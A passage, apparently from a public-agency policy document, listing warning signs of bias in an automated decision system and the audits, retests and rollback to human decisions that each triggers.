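| A lopsided month in the swap check, such as 43 flagged cases favouring one party and 19 the other | Full audit |
| Referees overturning drafts at different rates for different viewpoints | Test of the referees with matched practice files |
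| Reruns on appeal that reveal a gap | New audit of that type of claim |

With about 62 flagged cases a month, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 43 to 19 less than once in 200 months. If the system fails a retest, the agency returns to the last version that passed, or to human decisions, and reopens the refusals the failed version issued.
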